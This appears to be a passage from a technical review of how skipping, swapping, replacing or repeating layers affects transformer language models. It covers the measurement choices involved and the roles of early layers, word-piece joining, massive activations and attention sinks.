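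Skipping layers also hurt ARC and GSM8K more than the other tasks, even though the remaining layers stayed in their original order. This weakens the case for order, because some of the difference may arise because these tasks are more sensitive to any damage. One slip can spoil a written solution, for example, but that can't be the whole explanation, since ARC is multiple choice. The block exchanges by Kapl and colleagues provide some independent support for the role of order. They reduced accuracy more on a synthetic reasoning task that involves assigning values to variables than on LAMBADA.

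### Can one layer stand in for another?

Sun and colleagues replaced many layers at once, while Garcia tested one pair of layers at a time and compared replacing with swapping. For replacement, Garcia measured the KL divergence from the original model with layer i replaced by a copy of layer j, and again with j replaced by a copy of i, and recorded the larger value. A swap needs only one measurement because swapping i with j is the same as swapping j with i.

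Garcia tested replacement on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, using 100 varied passages of 128 tokens. Layers 4 and 5 were the closest pair, with a KL divergence of 0.036. Another 17 pairs were below 0.05, and 98 pairs in total were below 0.10. Most of the closest pairs were among layers 4 to 8. Replacement between layers 0 and 1 gave a divergence of 2.60, about 70 times the figure for layers 4 and 5. The exact ranking depends on the text. With Wikipedia passages, the closest neighbours were layers 1 and 2.

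Garcia also reports values above 2.0 for every pair containing the first or last layer, but values below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, with layers 0 and 1 as the only exception. These statements contradict each other for layers 22 and 23, so it is unclear whether the last layer of GPT-2 Medium and its neighbour can replace each other. Even a large value would be compatible with the mild effect of swapping them, because a swap keeps the last layer's computation, while replacement can lose it.

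Even for the closest pair of layers, 4 and 5, replacing one with a copy of the other raised perplexity more than skipping layer 5 did. The intact GPT-2 Medium had a perplexity of 19.19. Skipping layer 5 raised it by 5.1 percent, running layer 4 in both positions raised it by 6.6 percent, and running layer 5 in both raised it by 5.5 percent. Using the average of the two layers' parameters in both positions was far worse, with a KL divergence of 1.85. The layers have similar effects on the output but different parameters, and averaging those parameters doesn't reproduce the effect of either layer.

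### Two models in which the tests disagree

In larger models, swapping two layers can change the output much less than replacing one with the other. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers up to three places apart. No replacement gave a KL divergence below 0.10, but 18 swaps did. For layers 25 and 26, the swap gave 0.056 and replacement 0.334. By Garcia's measure, these two layers can be swapped fairly safely, but neither can replace the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping again had a smaller effect than replacement for each of the 31 neighbouring pairs, but the effect of replacement was also small, with a divergence below 0.05 for 27 pairs.

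Garcia then used the two measures to choose which layers to remove. Each layer's score was its lowest divergence with any partner, and the layers with the lowest scores were to be removed first. The table gives the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Layers removed | Qwen3-8B, by replacement | Qwen3-8B, by swapping | Llama 3.1 8B, by replacement | Llama 3.1 8B, by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
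| 1 | 11.2% | 2.5% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 48.1% | 10.2% | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 116.5% | 45.4% | 84.7% | 85.0% |

For three removals in Qwen, the replacement measure selected layers 28, 31 and 32, and the swapping measure selected 15, 17 and 20. The measures also selected different layers in Llama, 9 to 11 and 24 to 26, but removing either set did almost the same harm. Garcia's explanation is that most Llama layers have a close substitute nearby, so both measures select layers that the model can spare. In Qwen no layer has a close substitute, and a replacement score gives little indication of which layer is safe to remove.

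The results for Qwen need caution because the reported removals don't follow from the published scores. Swapping layers 25 and 26 gave the lowest divergence of any swap, so by the stated rule one of them should have been removed first, but the reported choice was layer 17. For replacement, the lowest divergence was between layers 15 and 17, but the reported choice was layer 32. The figures for three and five removals by swapping also come from a version that confined the choice to layers 15 to 21. Without that restriction, the increases were 15.3 and 55.1 percent. Removing three random layers gave an increase of 17.2 percent, only slightly more than the unrestricted choice by swapping and much less than the choice by replacement. In Llama, removing three random layers gave an increase of 40.4 percent, about the same as choosing by either measure, though both measures did better than a random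 choice for one or five layers.

The evidence for a gap between swapping and replacement is stronger than the evidence for using that gap to choose which layers to remove. The gap widens during training: the average difference between the two divergences for neighbouring layers rose from 0.03 to 0.40 in Pythia 1.4B, and from 0.04 to 0.26 in Pythia 410M. Layers apparently become specialised, while the order of immediate neighbours still matters fairly little. The gap narrows as the layers get further apart. In Qwen3-8B, swapping neighbours gave on average about half the divergence of replacement, but for layers three places apart the two were nearly equal. Swapping distant layers also changes their order relative to every layer between them, so it can disturb more of the layers' responses to one another.

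### Running a layer again

Unlike replacement, an extra pass through a layer leaves all the other layers running. To first order, a second pass through layer f adds f + J_f f to the stream. If the layer writes a fixed piece of information, the second pass roughly doubles that information, and the error is about as large as the error from skipping the layer but in the opposite direction. If the layer instead moves an estimate halfway to its target, J_f f cancels half of the second f, so the second pass covers half of the remaining distance. Only a layer that refines an estimate in this way should benefit from repetition.

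Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of five layers, running each layer twice in a row, as in 5-5-6-6-7-7. In the second half of the network, this lowered the entropy of the output below that of the original model. Earlier repeats had less effect. They link this to residual sharpening, a proposed stage in which the final layers suppress unlikely tokens. Lower entropy means the model is more confident, which can make its predictions better or worse. They also report that repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the depth improved benchmark scores, and they show results on HellaSwag for Qwen 2.5 models.

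Other attempts to improve trained models in this way have mostly failed. Sun and colleagues ran layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times and never beat the intact model. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested every possible block of consecutive layers in Gemma 2 2B, running each block three times, so that layers 5 and 6 would run as 5-6-5-6-5-6. Every version scored below the original model's 68.75 percent on WinoGrande, and some did little better than guessing.

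Lys and colleagues suspected that the extra passes pushed the stream out of its normal range, so they averaged the results of those passes with the stream from the ordinary single pass. With this change, the best block for Gemma 2 2B was layers 10 to 13, near the middle, and accuracy on WinoGrande rose to 69.53 percent. They had also used WinoGrande to choose the block, which favours that result. On other tasks the Gemma models usually gained a little, while Llama 3 8B gained on some and lost on others. Every gain from simple averaging was smaller than its reported margin of error, but because the versions answered the same questions, a paired comparison might detect smaller differences. Adding random noise of the same size usually failed to improve accuracy or reduced it, so the small gains from averaging may reflect some real refinement.

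Training appears to matter more than the choice of block. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that repeating four middle layers as much as doubled accuracy on a synthetic copying task in models grown during training, like those in the experiments by Kapl and colleagues. The first extra pass helped most, a second usually gave the best score, and further passes often lowered it. A model of ordinary design and training rarely benefited. The grown models were never looped during training, but their middle layers began as copies of one another and may have stayed similar enough for the output of one block to work as input to another.

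Other researchers train models with repeated layers from the start. One design in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) repeats a middle block of layers but keeps separate layers at the start and end of the network, on the view that the first and last layers have special roles. On synthetic reasoning tasks, it matched or outperformed an ordinary model with more parameters.

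## How much does the answer depend on the way damage is measured?

Two experiments on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B gave different results for its last layers. Westerhoff and colleagues found that skipping layers beyond layer 25 hardly affected its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time and had the model write out solutions to the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last) caused large losses, of more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tests or from how the researchers ran them. A list of a model's important layers therefore holds only for a particular task, scoring method and removal method.

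### Choosing an answer or writing one

Song and colleagues also varied the scoring while keeping the questions the same. They removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested each altered model on MMLU in three ways. In two of them, the researchers calculated the score from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, without having it generate text. In the third, the model generated text until it reached a final answer.

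When they scored probabilities, the damage was concentrated in the earliest layers of both models. When the models had to write, removing middle and later layers also lowered accuracy substantially. Harder questions can't explain the difference, since all three tests used the same exam. The MMLU results appear only as graphs, but the other tests give an idea of the scale:

| Test | Model | Scoring | Largest fall in accuracy | Costliest layers |
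|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a stored value by its key | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | 80 points | First few |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | 30 or 50 points, depending on the formula | Early |
| MathQA (multiple choice) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | 6 or 8 points, depending on the formula | Early, with some damage in the middle |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | Written solution | About 60 points | Early and middle |
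| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Written solution | More than 50 points | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 |

Llama's mathematics score fell by at most 8 points when the test required ranking given answers and by about 60 when it required writing a solution. Part of that gap may reflect how far its original score on each test was above chance.

Generating text gives a damaged model more ways to fail, but not every fault lowers its score. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that Mistral 7B without layer 24 did no worse on the tasks but produced much more repetitive text, rambling on after it had given a valid answer.

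### The right choice with a much worse perplexity

Multiple-choice scoring can also miss damage that greatly raises perplexity. If z_i is the logit of token i, the softmax gives that token the probability exp(z_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary. A scorer choosing between answers A and B needs only the ratio of their probabilities, exp(z_A − z_B), in which Z cancels out. The loss on the right token is ln Z − z_right, which depends on every token's logit.

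Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and must choose among four letters. Damaging one layer leaves the letters' logits unchanged but raises the logits of all the other tokens from 0 to 4.

| | Intact model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right letter | 12 | 12 |
| Logit of each wrong letter | 10 | 10 |
| Logit of each of the other 49,996 tokens | 0 | 4 |
| Right letter's share of the probability on the four letters | 71% | 71% |
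| Probability of the right letter in the whole vocabulary | 58% | 5.5% |
| Perplexity on this token | 1.7 | 18 |

The damaged model picks the right letter by the same margin as before, but its perplexity is more than ten times higher. If the four letters were the decoder's only possible outputs, this damage would not change the loss.

In this example the right letter is still the most likely token, so the model would also write it. In real damaged models, a few other tokens often become more likely than the right one. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the individual weights of Qwen3-8B, rather than whole layers, and asked it the same questions in open and multiple-choice form. Of the questions that the intact model could answer in both forms, the pruned model could answer 28 percent only by choosing among four options. For these questions, the first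 token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. As a fraction of how far each score could fall, the loss was 0.21 for open answers and 0.05 for multiple choice.

The pruned model could often still produce the right answer when it was sampled several times. When the model always took the most likely token, pruning lowered its accuracy from 46.9 to 37.8 percent. But when Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, at least one was right for 56.3 percent of questions, compared with 57.0 percent before pruning. Strict grading may also exaggerate the loss on open-ended answers. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". The second answer counted as wrong, although it is compatible with the first.

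Perplexity can't replace accuracy, because a less accurate model can have a better (lower) perplexity. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 90 percent nine times out of ten and 0.01 percent the tenth time. Its perplexity is about 2.8. A second model gives the right token 50 percent seven times out of ten and 30 percent the other three times, when it prefers a wrong token. It makes three times as many mistakes, but its perplexity is about 2.3. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises to match. For models that predict numbers, squared error and rank correlation can likewise give conflicting results for the same change.

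### Mathematics, facts and summaries

The task can change which layers look important even when the model writes out its answers in every test. Nepal and colleagues found layers that were critical for mathematics but not for factual recall, and these layers stood out at all five difficulty levels and across branches of mathematics. Because the same layers remained critical after further training, the researchers trace their role to pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. They compared finished models, so the experiment doesn't show when in pretraining the layers acquire that role.

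Further training may still change how much damage removing a layer does. Song and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Both were vulnerable to losing early and middle layers, but the retrained version was slightly more robust to losing later ones. This is compatible with Nepal and colleagues' finding that the critical layers stay in the same place.

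Grading may explain some of the contrast between mathematics and facts. For the factual questions, Nepal and colleagues accepted any reply that contained a correct answer. For mathematics, they checked the final result, so a correct method followed by a mistake scored nothing. One problem asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5-7B correctly found the rate of 0.4 pages a minute, but then calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300.

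Shrestha and colleagues gave models 200 short problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially lowered both its accuracy and the probability of the right token. Errors that build up over several steps may make GSM8K scores worse, but they can't explain this drop, because only the first token was scored.

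The critical layers may not be specific to mathematics. Removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B also caused a sharp rise in unbalanced brackets in the model's code, but summaries of news articles remained largely intact after most single-layer deletions. Arithmetic and code require exact symbols, while a summary can be worded in many acceptable ways, so the difference may again depend partly on how much error the score allows.

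A layer's importance can also be measured by how much fine-tuning changes its weights. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compared this measure with the damage from bypassing each layer. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the two rankings tended to be reversed, with bypassing doing the most damage in early layers and fine-tuning changing late layers most. In the two largest models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the rankings were almost unrelated. Engineers therefore need different rankings for choosing which layers to retrain and which to delete.

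### Zero or an average

The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to affect the size of the damage more than it affects how the layers rank. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) compared the two methods in small language models trained on 20 billion tokens. These models split the usual transformer's work between a state stream, which stores context for later tokens, and a prediction stream, which works out the next token. The two streams share weights in the SPS design but have separate weights in Two-tower and Sequential. In Sequential, every prediction layer reads the final state.

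The table shows how much the average loss per token rose when Kim removed the first layer's contribution to one stream. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two methods' rankings of all 12 layers. The correlation is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model and stream | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
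| SPS, state | 3.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SPS, prediction | 4.28 | 3.27 | 0.98 |
| Two-tower, state | 4.59 | 8.33 | 0.97 |
| Two-tower, prediction | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Sequential, state | 3.85 | 6.16 | 0.89 |
| Sequential, prediction | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

In the SPS state stream, zero ablation multiplies perplexity by more than 30, and mean ablation only about doubles it. In the Two-tower state stream the order reverses, with factors of about 100 for zero ablation and 4,100 for mean ablation. But the rankings of the layers remain similar in every case. In versions with six layers per stream, the correlations were between 0.86 and 1.00. (Exchanging two neighbours in a list of six lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94.)

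*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that researchers usually regard zero ablation as harsher than mean ablation. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zero ablation did significantly less damage in image classifiers. Kim points out that mean ablation erases differences between positions in the text but still adds a nonzero vector at each one.

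The measured damage can differ more between two training runs of the same design than between zeroing and mean ablation. Zeroing the final state layer of Sequential raised the loss by 2.26 in one run and 0.56 in the other. Mean ablation raised it by 2.38 and 0.71. The published profiles of Llama and Qwen models each describe a single pretraining run, so the exact size of a peak may be partly due to chance in that run.

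The ranking of layers can change with the scoring method. For example, Garcia scored the layers of Qwen3-8B by replacing them and by swapping them, and the two methods selected different layers for removal.

### Lost work or unfamiliar input

These experiments are hard to interpret mainly because removing a layer both takes away its computation and gives the next layer an input unlike those it received in training. That input could ruin the output even if the missing computation was of little use, so a collapse after removal doesn't prove that the layer had a unique function.

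Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tried to separate the two effects in image classifiers. Mean ablation changes the stream by a vector equal to the block's average output minus its actual output. As a control, they added the same vector at the same point but shuffled its entries, which keeps its length but breaks its correspondence to what the block computed. If mean ablation does more harm than the control, the content of the block's output matters. If the two do equal harm, the damage may come only from disturbing the stream at that point.

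They ran both on 50,000 images. In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines attention with state-space blocks, removing one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled vectors lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary 12-layer transformer for images, mean ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control did, and in Swin-T, another transformer, by up to 1.0 point more.

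Losing a block's content can therefore harm an ordinary transformer, but a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the lost content caused the harm. The experiment is a limited guide to language models because it tested image classification and, in the two transformers, removed only the attention part of each layer. Shuffling can also put large values into entries that are normally small, which may itself be harmful. But Kousar and Zia got similar results for MambaVision with a second control that flips the signs of some entries without changing their sizes.

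Retraining offers a different kind of evidence, because it lets the remaining layers adapt to their new inputs. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from three language models and then trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the intact models:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy when intact | After removal | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
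| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | Not stated | 11.3% |

With retraining, Llama and Qwen regained roughly two thirds of what they had lost, which means much of the initial collapse was reversible. But retraining can teach the remaining layers to do the missing work as well as correct a mismatch. The remaining gap doesn't prove that the deleted layers were irreplaceable either, since longer training might have closed it. Minitron, made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, still had serious trouble with simple arithmetic after training on about 94 billion tokens, which suggests that some losses are hard to reverse. A more direct test, which researchers have used on tabular models, replaces the missing layer with a simple linear map.

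### Judging a layer without removing it

Some methods of choosing layers to delete avoid this difficulty by measuring how much each layer changes the direction of the stream. A layer counts as unimportant if the stream has nearly the same direction before and after it. But a small change in direction can determine the answer. For example, if the stream has a length of 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the direction changes by about half a degree. If the two leading answers differ only along the direction of that vector, the layer still determines which one scores higher.

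*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that this can happen with any dataset. Someone could construct a transformer that answers every item correctly but gets every item wrong without the layer that this measure ranks as least relevant. A constructed example doesn't show how often trained models behave this way, but the study also compared the measure with actual losses of performance and found it unreliable.

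Researchers can also look for the layer where a particular piece of information is easiest to read. To do this, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable from the stream. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned small models to report how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence, and trained a probe for that number at every layer. Jiang then removed the probe's direction from the stream at one layer at a time, a much smaller disturbance than skipping a layer. If h is the stream and w is a vector of length 1 in the probe's direction, the altered stream is h − (h·w)w.

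The table gives each loss as a share of the model's accuracy above chance, averaged over four fine-tuning runs. Layer numbering starts at 0. Mamba-130M is a state-space model, not a transformer.

| Model and number of layers | Probe most accurate at | Loss from disturbing that layer | Costliest layer to disturb | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 12 | Layer 11 | 18.6% | Layer 7 | 30.2% |
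| Pythia-410M, 24 | Layer 22 | 3.8% | Layer 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M, 24 | Layer 23 | 0.7% | Layer 19 | 46.3% |

In all three models, the layer where the probe read the number best came later than the layer where disturbing it did the most damage. The exact distance between them is uncertain. The largest losses varied widely between runs, and the probe was almost perfect from layer 6 of Pythia-160M onwards, so tiny differences determined its best layer. On two other tasks, probe accuracy and damage peaked in the same layer of Pythia-160M. The two measures differed most clearly in the last layer of Mamba, where the probe was 99 percent accurate but removing its direction had almost no effect.

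The residual stream can hold the same information in several directions. When Jiang removed one direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe was about as accurate as the old one in nearly every case. On the task of judging whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, removing one direction reduced Pythia-160M's accuracy above chance by at most 3.6 percent. Removing up to 256 directions reduced it by 71 percent, compared with 2 percent for the same number of random directions. The loss from removing one direction was small because other directions still carried the information, not because the model could do without it.

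## Why are the first layers the hardest to remove?

In most language models, removing a single layer does the most damage at the first layer or two, and the damage falls steeply after that. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Early layers may convert raw token vectors into the form that later layers use, and join the pieces of split words. Some early layers also produce very large values at the first token of a text, and attention in later layers may rely on them. Finally, an error made early passes through every later layer and may grow. These explanations are compatible, but they don't all imply that the same layer is critical, so the positions of the critical layers can help compare them.

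### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues divide a language model's work into four stages, based partly on the results of deleting and swapping layers and partly on measurements of intact models.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Deletions and swaps do great damage, and attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out properties of the text, such as the sense of a word | Probes read word senses best in the middle layers, while the logit lens still gives an uncertain prediction |
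| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidates for the next token | From about the midpoint, some neurons raise the scores of particular tokens, and the prediction narrows |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely tokens | Near the end, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them |

The boundaries between stages are approximate, and one layer can take part in several stages. The table can't by itself explain why the early layers are fragile, because their fragility is part of the evidence for a detokenization stage. An explanation needs separate evidence about what the early layers compute.

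### The first layer as an extension of the embedding

Lad and colleagues argue that the first layer differs in kind from the others because it converts each token's embedding into the form that later layers use. If the first layer is skipped, the token's identity is still in the residual stream, but the next layer receives it in an unfamiliar form. This would also explain why swapping the first two layers is catastrophic even though both still run.

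Basu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the stream that leaves layer 0 is about 11 times as long as the embedding that enters it. Skipping the layer must therefore change the stream by at least 10/11 of its normal length, or about 91 percent, whatever the direction of the missing vector. This suggests that later layers receive mostly what layer 0 adds and very little of the original embedding, although a few positions with much longer vectors than the rest could dominate the figure.

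Attention in the first layer can read the embeddings of earlier tokens, so Lad and colleagues' statement that this layer is "*only* a function of the current token" is wrong if taken literally. It is exactly true only of the first feed-forward network in the Pythia models, which runs in parallel with attention and so receives only the current token's embedding.

The first attention layer does use its access to earlier tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) calculated from GPT-2's weights how its first layer distributes attention. The layer favours nearby tokens, whatever they are, and tokens related to the current one. If the layer depended only on the current token, a table with one stored vector per token could replace it. Because it uses earlier tokens, the model can also lose some context when the layer is skipped.

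### Joining the pieces of a word

A tokenizer splits many words into fragments that mean little by themselves. To predict what follows such a word, the model has to combine the fragments, usually at the position of the last one, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones.

Attention in early layers is suited to joining word fragments. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each token gives to the 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens before it, and found that early layers favour nearby tokens much more than later ones do. They also ran Pythia 2.8B on 16-token sequences in which the last four tokens formed a word, such as "refurbishments". One attention head in layer 2 moved information from the earlier fragments to the last, which attended most strongly to the first fragment of the word. Sequences without such a word didn't produce this pattern. Such heads are called subjoiner heads.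 *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that attention from the second half of a split word to the first half was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to about 90 percent.

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not whether the information matters. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested whether it matters by intervening in the computation. They artificially split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token into two pieces. Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the stream at the second piece and the stream for the unsplit word, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, but "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

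A low score affects the model's predictions. Llama 2 continued "ad" + "vanced" with words such as "technology", as it would after the whole word "advanced". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

To find the layers responsible, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component from a successful run into a failed one, a method called activation patching. They measured how far this moved the failed run towards the word from the successful run:

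| Pair of split words | Layer 1 attention output copied | Layer 1 feed-forward output copied |
|---|---|---|
| Different first piece, same second piece | 53% of the gap closed | Less than 28% |
| Same first piece, different second piece | 1% | 53% |

Attention in layer 1 therefore brings in information from the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the second. Copying components of layer 0 had no effect when the first pieces differed. So Lad and colleagues' statement about the first layer is a fairly good approximation for this task in Llama 2.

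When Busigin and Pinter set the feed-forward output of layer 1 to zero at the second piece, the average similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the feed-forward output of layer 0 did comparable damage, but removing that of any layer beyond layer 3 left the similarity above 0.93. Similarly, Basu and colleagues found that removing the whole of layer 0 or layer 1 from the same model was catastrophic.

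Losing the ability to join word pieces can't explain all of the damage. Many common words are single tokens, so a model that had lost only this ability should do badly after split words and fairly well elsewhere. Instead, models without their first layer spread their probability thinly over many tokens. Early attention also connects separate words, but this seems to matter less. Copying the attention output closed about 6 percent of the gap for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure.

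The timing of the joining also doesn't fit some models. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models from eight families and found that those with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, did most of the joining within 1 to 5 layers. Models with a learned vector for each position, the design GPT-2 uses, took 5 to 10 layers. But GPT-2's fragility is concentrated at the very start. When Basu and colleagues heavily compressed the first feed-forward matrix of layer 0 in GPT-2 Medium, perplexity rose from about 20 to 315,029. Compressing the same matrix in layer 1 gave a perplexity of 20.9. A change of form in layer 0 can explain such a sharp difference between the first two layers, but a task spread over several layers can't.

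### How massive activations and attention sinks form

In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream become hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual at one or two positions, most often the first token. These are called massive activations. In the same models, many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token even when it is irrelevant to the prediction. A token that draws attention this way is called an attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations lead to attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models.

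The process starts with the first token, which can attend only to itself because of the causal mask. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to its vector in every text, which pushes the vector towards one direction. In the seven models tested, at least 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first.

An early feed-forward network then amplifies the vector. In these models, the network multiplies two projections of its input together. If h is the normalised input and s is a vector of length 1 in the special direction, a few entries of the output are approximately

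λ(s·h)²,

where λ is very large. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output. Most other tokens have almost no component along s, so they escape the amplification, though full stops and line breaks sometimes go the same way as the first token.

The residual connection carries these values forward. Middle layers add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same entries, so the values persist until one or more late layers cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

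The last step is normalisation, which rescales each vector before attention. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Its length is about 1,002. After rescaling to a length of 64 (the square root of 4,096), the large entry is about 63.9 and the others are about 0.064. Any information the small entries held about the token is almost gone. Attention computes the first token's key from such a vector, so the key is nearly the same in every text. In some heads, the queries of other tokens lie close to this key, so the first token gets most of the attention.

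Attending to the first token can be useful because attention weights must sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds very little to the stream. The sink works roughly as an off switch, and heads that are switched off are easy to remove. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting 12.5 percent of components, chosen by how strongly they attend to the first token, lowered average multiple-choice accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 in Qwen3-4B. The sink itself is harder to remove, because the heads would then have to spread their attention over ordinary tokens and add their values to the stream.

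### What happens without the sinks

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the source of the attention sinks in Llama 3 8B by deleting only the output of layer 0's feed-forward network at the first token. The sink rate is the share of heads in each layer that give the first token an average attention of at least 0.3. It is normally between 0.85 and 1, but after the deletion it was 0 in every layer. The first token's vector normally grows to at least a hundred times the length of the others, but after the deletion it stayed within twice their length.

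In other models, several layers contribute to the massive activation, so removing one contribution only partly weakens the effect. These are layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 7B, and layers 0 and 5 to 7 in Pythia 410M. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention cases in which sinks remained after the deletion. They measured how the deletions affected attention, vector length and the variety of token vectors, but not perplexity or accuracy. The experiment therefore shows where the sinks come from, but not how much of the damage from skipping layer 0 is due to losing them.

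Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute the massive activation in each model to one layer, such as the seventh in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. When they removed that layer's feed-forward network from Qwen3-4B, large values still appeared at first but faded in deeper layers. This experiment, too, measured only activations.

They did measure a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average performance on five question-answering tests after a different intervention. In every layer after the massive activation appeared, they set some or all entries of the first token's vector to zero before it entered attention.

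| Share of entries set to zero | Average score | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 53.8 | 80.3 |
| 10% | 64.9 | 54.3 | 80.7 |
| All | 37.9 | 27.7 | 49.4 |
| All, with fine-tuning under the same condition | 62.2 | 52.4 | 77.2 |

Without fine-tuning, complete removal reduced scores to about the level of guessing, which is 25 percent on MMLU and 50 percent on PIQA. This is the best evidence here that a trained model can depend heavily on what attention reads at the first token. It is still indirect evidence about skipping a layer, because the intervention also deletes the first token's ordinary content and applies to many layers at once. The losses were much smaller on mathematics, where Shi and colleagues applied it to a single layer. Accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.3 percent on MATH500 and hardly changed on GSM8K.

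The last row of the table suggests that the dependence is a habit the model acquired in training, and one it can largely unlearn. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs:

| Design or training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
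| Gates that can turn down the output of attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second row has much smaller activations but almost as many sinks, while the last has activations ten times larger but far fewer sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks have separate functions. Massive activations keep a nearly constant vector available throughout the network, which works like an extra set of parameters. Sinks let individual heads attend to nearby words rather than distant text. Gates can do this too, so the gated models have little need for sinks. These findings do not make it safe to remove either massive activations or sinks from a model that already relies on them.

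Massive activations can't be the only cause of sinks in trained models either. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) compared 50 prompts in Qwen3. A sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of them and at layer 7 for the other 40. The massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups, too late to cause the sinks in the first group. The overall arrangement of the token vectors began to change two or three layers before a sink formed, and altering that arrangement changed later sinks in three other models.

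### When later layers amplify an early error

An error in layer 0 passes through more layers than an error anywhere else. Whether this makes it worse depends on how fast the error grows compared with the stream. Let h be the normal stream and e the difference between the normal and the altered one. Basu and colleagues define the relative error as V = |e|²/|h|² and measure how each layer changes it:

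ρ = V after the layer / V before it = (growth of |e|)² / (growth of |h|)².

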